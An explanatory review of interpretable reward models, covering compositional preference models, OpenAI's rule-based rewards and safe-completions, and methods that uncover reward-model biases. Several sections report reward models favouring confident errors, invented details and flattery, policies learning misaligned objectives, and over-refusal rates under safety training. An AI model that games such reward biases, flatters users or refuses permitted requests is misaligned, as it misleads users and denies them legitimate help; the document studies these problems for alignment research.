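The rank correlation between the two scorers' columns is only 0.27, and readability changes sign, although Go and colleagues describe the order as generally consistent except for a few attributes. Both columns explain the same human choices, so the weights depend heavily on the scorer and don't directly measure what raters care about. Most of the attributes also correlate positively with each other, which makes it hard to estimate how the weight is divided among them, as with helpfulness and correctness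 in HelpSteer2.

One of their examples has two replies about the history of the Mona Lisa. Reply A attributes it to Leonardo da Vinci. Reply B names a painter who doesn't exist and dates the painting to the late 18th century. Go and colleagues print GPT-3.5's scores for five attributes:

| Attribute | Score of A | Score of B | Weight × (A − B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 1.909 | 0.859 | +0.26 |
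| Readability | 0.880 | 0.239 | +0.12 |
| Enough detail | 1.901 | 1.901 | 0 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | 0.278 | +0.26 |
| Considers context | 2.588 | −0.239 | +0.12 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.76** |

Using only these five attributes, the model predicts a 0.68 probability that people prefer A. Reply B is false, yet its factuality score is above average. "Angel", a one-word answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, scores −0.851 on factuality, the same as a short reply attributing the Mona Lisa to Bernini. The factuality score may therefore depend partly on how complete an answer looks, though the handful of printed examples is too small to tell how often this happens.

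### Agreement with people and best-of-N results

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model with GPT-4 as the scorer. The rebuilt model picked the reply that people preferred in 68.9% of comparisons from HH-RLHF and 65.9% from SHP, a dataset of Reddit replies. They then replaced the handwritten list with attributes that GPT-4o proposed from the text, keeping those that best helped another language model predict the text. With fifty of these attributes, accuracy was 68.1% on HH-RLHF and 67.9% on SHP, so the automatic list was about as good as the handwritten one but needed more attributes.

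For the best-of-N tests, Go and colleagues had a small model, Flan-T5-Large, write up to 256 replies to each of 100 prompts. Like Gao and colleagues, they measured overoptimization by replacing human raters with a reward model trained on a much larger dataset. The rank correlations in the table show whether that model's average score rose with each competing reward model's own score as n grew.

In a separate test, Claude 2 compared each model's favorite of 16 replies with a random one from the same 16.

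| Model | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard, fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Standard, larger dataset | — | — | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The two Flan-T5 models make the fairest comparison because they use the same network and data. Cost limited the GPT-3.5 version to n = 16 (a KL divergence of 1.8), while the others went up to n = 256 (4.5). Rank correlation also ignores the size of any gap, so it would still be 1 if the competing model's score rose sharply while the larger-data model's rose only slightly.

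The decomposition itself may have contributed little to the win rates. Go and colleagues also tested Flan-T5 with a single prompt about helpfulness, and it won 70.7% of HH-RLHF comparisons. This prompt accounts for 11.9 points of the compositional Flan-T5 model's 15.4-point advantage over the standard one. The other 13 attributes add 3.5 points, which is within the noise. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from prompting a general model instead of fine-tuning it on a small dataset. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset may have been too small for the standard model, and the result for the larger dataset fits that explanation.

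### Why few weights resist overfitting

A regression with 14 weights can't learn many accidental patterns from thousands of comparisons, whereas a standard reward model fits billions of parameters to the same data. With C attributes and M comparisons, the sampling error in the regression's fitted reward has a variance of roughly 2C/M, assuming that most comparisons are close and that the two replies in each are independent. For 14 attributes and 10,000 comparisons, the standard deviation is about 0.05, which is small next to the 0.76 in the Mona Lisa example. With 500 comparisons, it is still only 0.24.

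Go and colleagues tested this by training two compositional models on separate halves of the data, and two standard models in the same way. In each pair, one model chose the best of n replies, and both scored the choice. The compositional models gave similar scores even when n was 256, while the standard models' scores diverged as n increased. With less training data, the compositional models were consistent when trained on about 500 or more comparisons.

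Both compositional models get their attribute scores from the same scorer, so they share its mistakes, and this test can't detect those mistakes. Having few weights limits what the regression can learn from the preference data, but a policy can still exploit errors in the scores.

The same problem affects monitoring. Go and colleagues tracked the attribute scores of the chosen replies as n increased, and found that detail and attention to context rose more than readability. These scores are useful for seeing what the optimization favors, but not for checking whether the replies became more detailed.

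A short list and a linear rule also miss part of what people prefer. As in NVIDIA's models, the weights can't adapt to the prompt, and extra detail earns the same reward in a false reply as in a true one. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some true reward that no weighted sum of those criteria predicts better than a constant. The proof constructs such a reward, so it doesn't show that human preferences are like this. The 68.9% agreement on HH-RLHF shows that Go and colleagues' list does capture part of those preferences. CARMO instead has a language model write new criteria for each prompt, as later reinforcement learning methods also do.

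Current models would probably do better than GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 as scorers, since Go and colleagues found that win rates rose steadily as they increased the scorer from 80 million to 3 billion parameters. The more recent *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) instead prompts a judge model to compare two items and justify its choice, then infers both the attributes and their scores from the reasons the judge cites.

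### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI used a prompted grader to train GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a GPT-4 classifier that could sort responses into four categories: refusals in the desired style, refusals in an undesired style, disallowed content and safe answers. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) replaced this single classification with 21 true-or-false propositions, such as that a response contains a short apology, is judgmental, or refers to a safety policy.

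A grader model takes the prompt, the response and one proposition as input, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes the score. Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate when they answer narrow questions like these than when they apply a long set of rules at once. They labeled 518 responses by hand to check the grader and improve its prompts. Average accuracy was 93.6% for their largest grader and 43.8% for their smallest, which is worse than guessing.

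OpenAI's safety rules assign each request to one of three response types:

- A hard refusal should contain a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help, and nothing else.
- A soft refusal, for conversations about self-harm, should acknowledge the user's emotional state and gently encourage them to seek help.
- For safe requests, including those that merely look dangerous, the model should comply.

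The same proposition can count differently for each type. A short apology is required in a hard refusal, for example, while encouragement to seek professional help is undesirable there but required in a soft refusal. Mu and colleagues also combine the propositions into five classes, which range from "ideal" to "disallowed". To get a class score, they multiply the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then rescale so that the five scores sum to 1. The total reward is

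R_total(x, y) = R_help(x, y) + Σₖ wₖ · cₖ(x, y)

Here cₖ is the score for a proposition or class, and R_help is an ordinary single-score reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons that include no potentially unsafe requests.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that needs a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the disallowed content. The safety rules determine the ranking, so no annotator has to compare them. The weights minimize

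max(0, 1 + R_total(x, worse) − R_total(x, better))

averaged over all pairs. This loss reaches zero when the better response leads by at least 1. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each response type were enough.

### One refusal, step by step

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the model apologizes, declines and adds that the user should be ashamed. This simplified calculation uses four propositions and three of the five classes, with invented probabilities from the grader: 0.95 for an apology, 0.98 for inability to comply, 0.90 for judgmental language and 0.01 for disallowed content. The class scores before rescaling are

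- Ideal: 0.95 × 0.98 × (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.092
- Unacceptable: 0.90 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.891
- Disallowed: 0.01

Dividing by their sum, 0.993, gives 0.093, 0.897 and 0.010. Mu and colleagues tested a set of hand-chosen weights as an alternative to fitted ones, with 1 for ideal, −1/3 for unacceptable and −1 for disallowed. With these weights, the rule-based part of the reward is

0.093 − 0.897/3 − 0.010 = −0.22

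The table compares this refusal with two other responses. The helpfulness rewards are also invented.

| Response | R_help | Rule-based reward | Total | Total with rule weights × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain refusal | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 9.7 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.5 | −0.22 | 0.28 | −1.7 |
| Bomb instructions | 2.0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −8.0 |

The plain refusal scores higher in both cases, but with the original weights it leads the instructions by only 0.15. If the instructions' R_help score were 2.2 instead of 2.0, they would score higher than the refusal. The loss for this pair is 0.85, so fitting would increase the weights to widen the gap.

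Mu and colleagues tested different weights on a medium-sized model. With the original hand-chosen weights, only 2.9% of the model's responses to requests that needed a hard refusal were in the ideal style. Multiplying those weights by 10 raised this to 67.5%, and the fitted weights raised it to 76.7%.

### Safety and over-refusal

The main experiment compared three ways of training a model of about GPT-4's size. One used only helpfulness data, another added human comparisons of responses to safety-related prompts, and the third used rule-based rewards. The first two columns come from human evaluation. The last column shows how often Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labeled responses as safe on unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations.

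| Training | Safe | Did not refuse safe requests | Safe on real unsafe prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into an F1 score, which weights them equally. Rule-based rewards score 97.1, human comparisons 91.7, and helpfulness data alone 95.8. A developer who considers an unsafe response much worse than an unnecessary refusal might still prefer human comparisons. On the real prompts, Llama Guard flagged 4.8% of responses from the rule-based model and 1.2% from the model trained on human comparisons.

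The human evaluation was also small, with 70 prompts that required a refusal, and the evaluators were researchers on the team. The 1.3-point lead there over helpfulness data alone could be noise, though the gap on real prompts is clear.

The human comparisons could perhaps have been better. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among their low-ranked responses, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These data made up just 1% of the reward model's training set. Mu and colleagues added handwritten refusals as bad examples and retrained, which gave the result in the table. A better-balanced dataset might reduce the remaining over-refusals.

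Rule-based rewards can also correct an overcautious reward model. When Mu and colleagues added them to the one trained on human safety comparisons, a medium-sized policy answered 91.7% of safe requests instead of 75.3%, while its safety score fell from 99.3% to 96.2%. (The column headings for these two measures appear to be swapped in the paper's appendix.)

These results are for models from 2024. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 model, OpenAI estimates that 99.95% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy. That figure covers ordinary conversations, whereas Mu and colleagues chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble.

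### Weights from raters and weights from rules

Annotators in one of OpenAI's experiments preferred replies about self-harm that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to people elsewhere. A compositional preference model would learn this bias. If its attributes included the presence of a phone number, that attribute would get a positive weight, which a developer could notice and set to zero. Without such an attribute, the regression might instead increase the weight on detail or helpfulness, where the bias would be hard to see. Similarly, the positive weight on length in Go and colleagues' model could reflect a bias or a real benefit of longer replies.

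In the rule-based system, whoever writes the rules decides how the safety responses rank, rather than the raters. Under the rules for soft refusals, links and other resources count against a response, so the fitted weights should favor a reply without the hotline number. But many people would want a reply about suicide to include a local hotline, and the proposition doesn't distinguish a useful number from a useless one.

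Human raters still influence the total through R_help, and the grader can add its own biases. The weights are fitted so that the total reward ranks responses correctly, which makes them depend on faults in R_help as well as on OpenAI's priorities. If R_help scores judgmental refusals too highly, for example, the penalty on judgmental language has to be larger to correct the ranking. A new helpfulness model would therefore need newly fitted weights.

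Rules are easier to revise than human labels. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told VentureBeat that a policy may already have changed by the time the team finishes discussing its details. With rule-based rewards, a policy change requires new synthetic rankings and a quick fit instead of new annotations. The language model still needs more training to learn the new behavior.

### Information that bypasses the propositions

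R_help reads the whole response, so information can affect the total reward without passing through any named proposition. Two refusals with identical grader scores can get different rewards, and the difference can't be traced to the propositions. Koh and colleagues warned about the same kind of side channel in image models.

The proposition and class scores are all between 0 and 1, which limits how much they can change the reward. With the hand-chosen weights, the rule-based part ranges from −1 to 1, but R_help has no such limit. If a policy found an unsafe response that gained more than 2 points from R_help, training would reinforce it regardless of the grader's scores. Larger weights raise this threshold but don't remove it.

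The side channel is intentional. In *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI explains that it makes the rules only as strong as necessary so that the ordinary reward model can still guide qualities such as writing style. Mu and colleagues also trained a medium-sized model without R_help on the safety-related prompts. It scored 94.1% on safety, compared with 94.5% for the full system, and answered 91.3% of safe requests, compared with 93.7%. Both differences are within the noise. The full system's results on these measures therefore came mostly from the propositions, but the measures don't test the quality of the answers to safe requests.

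*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes another hybrid, which combines embeddings of the text with four named features: length, signs of refusal, toxicity and the similarity between prompt and response. The best version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.84. The embeddings are a side channel too, since they can carry information about length or toxicity.

### Safe-completions in GPT-5

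OpenAI had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models. In August 2025 it introduced a different safety reward with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that rewards the most helpful answer within the safety rules, instead of training the model to choose between complying and refusing. According to OpenAI, all the GPT-5 models use it. For safety-related prompts, the reward is

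r(x, y) = h(x, y) · s(x, y)

where h is a helpfulness score and s a safety score, both between 0 and 1. There are no weights to fit. A response with s = 0 gets no reward however helpful it is, so helpfulness can't outweigh a severe violation as it can in a sum. There is also no extra term to bypass the two named scores. But two scores explain much less than 21 propositions, and each comes from a reward model that could have hidden biases.

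Multiplying the scores can still give a mild violation a higher reward than a safe response. If a detailed answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, their rewards are 0.18 and 0.10. A refusal that suggests useful alternatives, with scores of 0.5 and 1, gets 0.5, more than either. Because the helpfulness score gives credit for such alternatives, the new reward is higher for refusals that explain themselves and offer other help. This reverses an earlier rule from Mu and colleagues, whose ideal hard refusal contained no additional content.

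Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise similar models, one with safe-completions and the other with refusal training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the second's. They found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%, with the rest tied. The models also differed in their fine-tuning examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores. The test also didn't compare safe-completions directly with rule-based rewards.

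## Recovering what raters and reward models favour

The systems described so far start from a list of attributes. Researchers can also work backwards from people's choices, or from a finished single-score reward model, and search for the attributes behind them. This could reveal a bias that nobody thought to list.

But an attribute can predict a reward model's choices without affecting them. Suppose a reward model responds only to whether an answer contains a concrete list, and in 80% of pairs the answer with the list also sounds more confident. An explanation based only on confidence would match 80% of the model's choices, yet making an answer more confident would leave its reward unchanged. To find out which attributes matter, researchers have to change something, such as the response, the training labels or the reward that a policy learns from.

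### Rubrics that imitate a reward model

OpenAI's ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization) searches for a rubric that makes a language model judge agree with a reward model. As Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, the judge itself stays fixed, and only the rubric in its prompt changes. The search minimizes

E[KL(p_RM ‖ p_judge)]

where p_RM and p_judge are the probabilities that the reward model and the judge give to the first response being better. If the reward model's probability is 0.8, a judge at 0.6 adds 0.09 to the loss and a judge at 0.4 adds 0.33. The rubric therefore has to match the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

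A second language model writes the rubrics. In each round it proposes several, the judge applies them to a set of response pairs, and reinforcement learning makes the better-matching rubrics more likely. The results also go into the prompt for the next round.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on data from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on data from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well.

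| | Rubric for ordinary users | Rubric for policy experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First priorities | Relevance, then concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names | The exact answer requested with few extras, then accuracy |
| Errors | Deliverables "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" | Penalty for invented details |
| Tone | Confident, affirming the user's view | Natural, without excessive validation |
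| Uncertainty | Penalty for too much caution or refusing to guess | A targeted question is better than a guess |

Training a policy on the first reward model could produce confident answers whose errors only show up on a close reading. Sodhi and colleagues also warn that it could make the policy more flattering or agreeable, as happened with the 2025 GPT-4o update.

The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so the contrast doesn't come only from their preferences. A reward model can also have biases that don't come from raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* traces some to the language model that developers started from, and Christian and colleagues found that reward models overvalue common tokens. ARGO's rubrics are therefore better evidence about the reward model than about the people who trained it.

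Developers can skip the reward model and fit rubrics directly to the raters' choices, but this worked less well. For ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy, while those trained on the raw choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in human preferences. Elsewhere in their post, accuracy means agreement with the reward model. If it means the same here, rubrics trained on that model's labels had an advantage in the test, which would explain part of the gap.

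The rubrics for the expert reward model became simpler as their accuracy improved. Early ones had elaborate caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for a response with invented citations. Later ones had explicit weights, including 30% for completing the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. The final rubrics dropped most of these weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. A developer can read the criteria in these rubrics but can't see how the judge, which is another language model, weighs them against each other.

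ARGO's evidence is correlational, because nobody changed one property of a response and rescored it with the reward model. In one example, a reward model for web design preferred a page with a better layout despite its broken buttons, and the rubric accordingly put layout above function. Repairing only the buttons and rescoring the page would show whether they affect the reward at all. Sodhi and colleagues caution that deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric may not have the intended effect on a policy trained with that rubric.

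### Features in people's choices

WIMHF, from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, starts from the choices themselves and has three steps:

1. Convert both responses in each pair to embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
2. Have GPT-5 describe each feature from five pairs where it is strong. Another model then uses the description to label 300 new pairs, and the feature stays only if those labels correlate with its actual values.
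3. Estimate how each feature affects the chance of winning, using a logistic regression that holds the difference in length constant.

The check in the second step is valuable because automatic descriptions can be badly wrong, as most of those printed for SteerRM's formatting features were. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) had already compressed preference data into written principles by prompting a language model. WIMHF found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as that method.

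A few features explain much of what is predictable about raters' choices. Across seven datasets, they predicted choices with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model and 0.5 for guessing. Movva and colleagues calculate that this is 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. However, they removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. WIMHF would therefore be poor at finding a preference for confident errors, like the one in ARGO's rubric for ordinary users.

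It did find other unwanted preferences. On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When the refusal feature was strong, the request was usually toxic and the other response often complied. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Preferences also conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, so a reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets gets contradictory signals.

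A feature's name can still suggest the wrong reason for a choice. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn the correlation and penalize sustainability where it is relevant. Developers can therefore use such correlations to anticipate what a reward model might learn, even if the correlations don't reflect the raters' reasons.

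Some annotators in that dataset explained their choices in writing. In 60.4% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive ones. This is some evidence that the features reflect people's reasons, though people often describe their own reasons inaccurately and a language model judged the matches.

### Changing the labels

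Movva and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on LMArena's choices picked the safe response in 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. When they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 training pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear change in the other categories.

This intervention shows that the labels on those pairs helped make the reward model unsafe. It doesn't isolate the raters' dislike of refusals, because swapping a label also reverses the preference for everything else that differs between the two responses. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

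The same correction changes LMArena's chatbot rankings, which depend on the same kind of choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50.

Some disagreements between annotators don't need correcting. Annotators in Community Alignment differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs or bullet points. Most preferred bullet points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. The researchers fitted a separate weight for each annotator on this one feature, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, and prediction improved by at most 1.1%. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer personalize formatting without also personalizing political content.

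### Training a policy on the recovered attributes

If a list of attributes captures what a reward model rewards, training a policy on the list should give similar results to training on the original reward. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) tests this with a method called Obj-Disco, which examines copies of a policy saved at different points in its training. At each step, the method selects the prompts where the current list explains the reward worst, and a language model proposes trends in the responses that might account for the error. The proposal that reduces the error most joins the list if several judge models score it consistently with its description and its average score follows a predictable trend over training.

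A fitted function combines the attributes into a new reward, and Chen and colleagues train a second policy on it. They measure success by

Model-Fit = (average original reward of the second policy) / (average original reward of the first policy)

Obj-Disco consistently scored above 90%, including with open-source reward models. This result is stronger evidence than predicting choices would be, because the recovered attributes had to guide training by themselves.

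The ratio can be misleading, though, because it depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose the starting policy has an average reward of 2, the first trained policy 4 and the second 3. Model-Fit is 3/4, or 75%, although the second policy improved only half as much as the first. Adding 10 to every reward changes neither policy's behavior, but raises Model-Fit to 13/14, or 93%. The share of the improvement, (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 50%, stays the same when a constant is added to every reward.

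Chen and colleagues also showed people a response from the first policy and asked them to pick the most similar of four others. Participants picked the Obj-Disco policy's response 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the next-best method and 20.6% for the untrained model. Guessing would give 25%, so even the Obj-Disco policy's behavior was far from an obvious match.

Its most practical use may be in safety audits. Chen and colleagues applied it to a policy trained on an open-source reward model for helpfulness. In 20 of 34 runs, it identified a misaligned objective, such as becoming more permissive about discussing illegal or unethical acts. Choosing from a fixed list of 15 objectives identified one in 15 runs, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A single run of the search misses the problem about 41% of the time, so auditors would do better to run it several times. If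 runs are independent, three runs would all miss it only about 7% of the time.

### Editing the responses

For RATE, Reber and colleagues edited responses to test attributes they had chosen in advance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), who are not the teams behind HelpSteer and ArmoRM, automated that choice in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. A language model looks at responses with their rewards and proposes attributes that might explain the high scores. Other models then write versions of each response with and without the attribute. An attribute counts as a bias if the reward model gives the versions with it a higher average reward, while a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the versions without it. The search keeps the most promising candidates and tries variations on them.

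Researchers searched for biases in an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. For the final test, three models from different companies edited responses to new prompts, and 10 of the 17 candidate biases passed.

The strangest bias was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics. The search began with the hypothesis that the reward model favoured minor typing errors, because one sampled response contained a typo. But in edited responses, such errors lowered the reward by 0.40 on average. Repeated words lowered it by 0.76, while extra spaces raised it by 0.91. Without these edits, typos might have remained the explanation.

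Edits can also confirm an attribute that is narrower than the reward model's actual bias. For questions about made-up events, the search found that the reward model favored responses with a quotation attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a more general bias and tested invented details of any kind. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the responses with them only 15.6% of the time.

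These experiments have two main limits. First, an edit may change more than the intended attribute, and using three editing models reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Second, a policy may never learn a bias that the edits reveal. For example, training can rarely reward triple spaces if the policy almost never writes them.

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, the explainer, to name specific behaviors that might explain why a reward model scored one response higher than another. They tested each behavior by adding it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the reward. They then used DPO to make the explainer more likely to give explanations that passed both tests. They measured how well the explanations predicted the reward model's choices and how often the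 edits changed the reward as expected. The ranges below cover three reward models, including FsfairX, and three sizes of explainer.

| Source of explanations | Predicted the reward model's choice | Passed both edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive explanations from predefined attributes | 72–74% | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 75–79% | 35–38% |
| RewardExplainer after DPO | 82–92% | 38–48% |

Explanations from predefined attributes predicted almost three-quarters of the choices, but only about a fifth of the explanations passed both edit tests. If each edit moved the reward up or down at random, 25% would pass. Even after training on the results of edits, RewardExplainer's explanations failed at least one test more than half the time. RewardExplainer gives several explanations for each pair, so together they could predict the choice well even if only one of them affects the reward.

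A failure doesn't always mean that the explanation was wrong, because a clumsy edit can lower a response's reward even if the added behavior would normally raise it. Still, the gap between the two columns is a good reason not to treat ARGO's 76% agreement as evidence that its criteria cause the reward model's choices.

### Bias inside the attribute ratings

Editing can show that a head named "correctness" responds to tone, but ratings alone may not, because tone can affect the ratings too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. These are the percentages of answers marked as containing errors, leaving out refusals:

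| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, but the researchers found the most there. A correctness head trained on the crowdworkers' labels could therefore learn to reward the authoritative style despite its high error rate. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, so the ranking of the five by error rate is uncertain, but the 22-point gap for authoritative answers is large. The instructions also changed more than tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong.

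*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) separates tone from content better, because it applies the same tone changes to sound and flawed reasoning. Confident wording lowered the log-odds that people noticed an error by 0.49, enough to reduce a 50% detection rate to 38%. It had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the reasoning or said they trusted it, so asking about trust would not have revealed the missed errors.

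Raters' general impressions of an answer also affect how they rate its individual attributes. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less factual, yet raters marked more factual errors in them. The same tendency may contribute to the high correlation between helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2.

A decomposition built on such labels can hide the bias completely. Suppose raters score correctness as

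a = q + b · t

where q is true correctness, t is confidence of tone and b is the effect of tone on their judgment. Suppose also that their overall preference depends only on how correct they think the response is, so the reward is w · a. A developer who fits weights to the correctness ratings and a separate tone score will find a weight of w on correctness and zero on tone. But substituting for a gives

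reward = w · q + w · b · t

With w = 0.8 and b = 0.5, each extra point of confidence raises the reward by 0.4, even though the fitted weights suggest that tone has no effect. To detect this effect, the developer needs either correctness labels from people who have carefully checked the facts or pairs of responses that differ only in tone.

Language model judges don't clearly solve the problem. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judges given several criteria tend to score them alike, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes judges that confuse fluency with relevance. By contrast, *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) found that when a language model reviewed feedback to students, most of its scores on separate dimensions were almost uncorrelated, while human reviewers' scores were more closely related. But low correlations don't show that the scores are valid, because random scores would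 be uncorrelated too.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with edits whose effect human annotators had confirmed. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit preserved the property being judged, but only 0.319 for changing it when an edit altered that property. They often noticed when a claim became broader, but largely missed when a claim was asserted more strongly. ARGO, WIMHF and Obj-Disco use language models to recognize attributes, so they could miss the same overconfidence that human raters miss.

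## Changing attribute weights and retraining

A developer who finds an unwanted attribute in a reward will want to change its weight, retrain the policy and see only that behavior change. Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI describe handwritten rubrics as steerable by construction, but doubt that deleting a criterion always has the intended effect on a trained policy. Mu and colleagues got far more refusals in the ideal style when they multiplied all their hand-chosen rule weights by ten at once. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested selective changes more directly in *From Constitutions to Control*. They built a reward from 89 criteria, changed the weights on a few, fine-tuned three language models on the edited rewards and measured which behaviors changed.

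### Earlier ways to set a trade-off

Earlier methods mostly controlled two or three objectives. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained a separate policy for each reward and then averaged the policies' parameters. With two policies, the mixture is

θ = λ · θ₁ + (1 − λ) · θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of parameters and λ sets the trade-off. A developer can choose λ after training. Averaging doesn't work for networks trained from scratch, but policies fine-tuned from the same starting model stay close enough together. On two summarization tasks, the mixtures were about as good as policies retrained for each weighting. The shortfall from an ideal point was 0.367 for the mixtures and 0.340 for the retrained policies on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit posts.

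*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained a single model with reward scores in its prompt, as SteerLM does. If a user weights helpfulness at 70% and harmlessness at 30%, the prompt specifies the maximum helpfulness score and a harmlessness score 60% of the way up its range. Training took 153 GPU-hours, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for separate reinforcement learning runs on five weightings.

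A user who requests specific scores can ask for a combination that no response could have, such as a very helpful summary of *Romeo and Juliet* in a few words. Wang, Lin and colleagues, some of whom later built ArmoRM, avoided this in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (2024) by putting the weights in the prompt instead. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, an answer that scores 70 on helpfulness and 60 on verbosity gets a reward of 20, and a shorter answer that scores 60 and 40 gets 24. Their model achieved better combinations of helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM or a DPO-trained model, as measured by the reward model that had selected its training data. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, their model still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with the DPO model. Gains measured by the reward model used in training may therefore be smaller under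 an independent judge.

All three methods let someone change the trade-off without retraining, whereas Gaebler and colleagues' method needs a new fine-tuning run for each setting. However, its reward covers far more behaviors, and a separate model judges the results.

### From a constitution to 329 criteria

The criteria come from Claude's constitution, a long public document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. Gaebler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 divide it into sections and turn each behavior it describes into a rubric item. Each item has a quotation from the constitution, a definition, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. One item measures whether a clever argument weakens the model's refusal to cross an absolute limit. A response scores 0 if the model refuses outright, even if it admits it can't rebut the argument. It scores 1 if the model weakens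 its refusal, for example by suggesting "just this once", and 2 if the model crosses the limit or comes close.

The full rubric has 329 items, and about 60% of them concern avoiding harm or being helpful. Gaebler and colleagues revised it over several rounds to meet four requirements:

- Coverage: the rubric should include a broad range of behaviors, well beyond the ones a developer plans to change. Otherwise a new weight could shift behaviors that nobody scores.
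- Coherence: each item should measure one behavior.
- Monotonicity: a higher score should always mean more of that behavior.
- Judgeability: a grader should be able to score the item consistently from the available information, including when the behavior doesn't come up.

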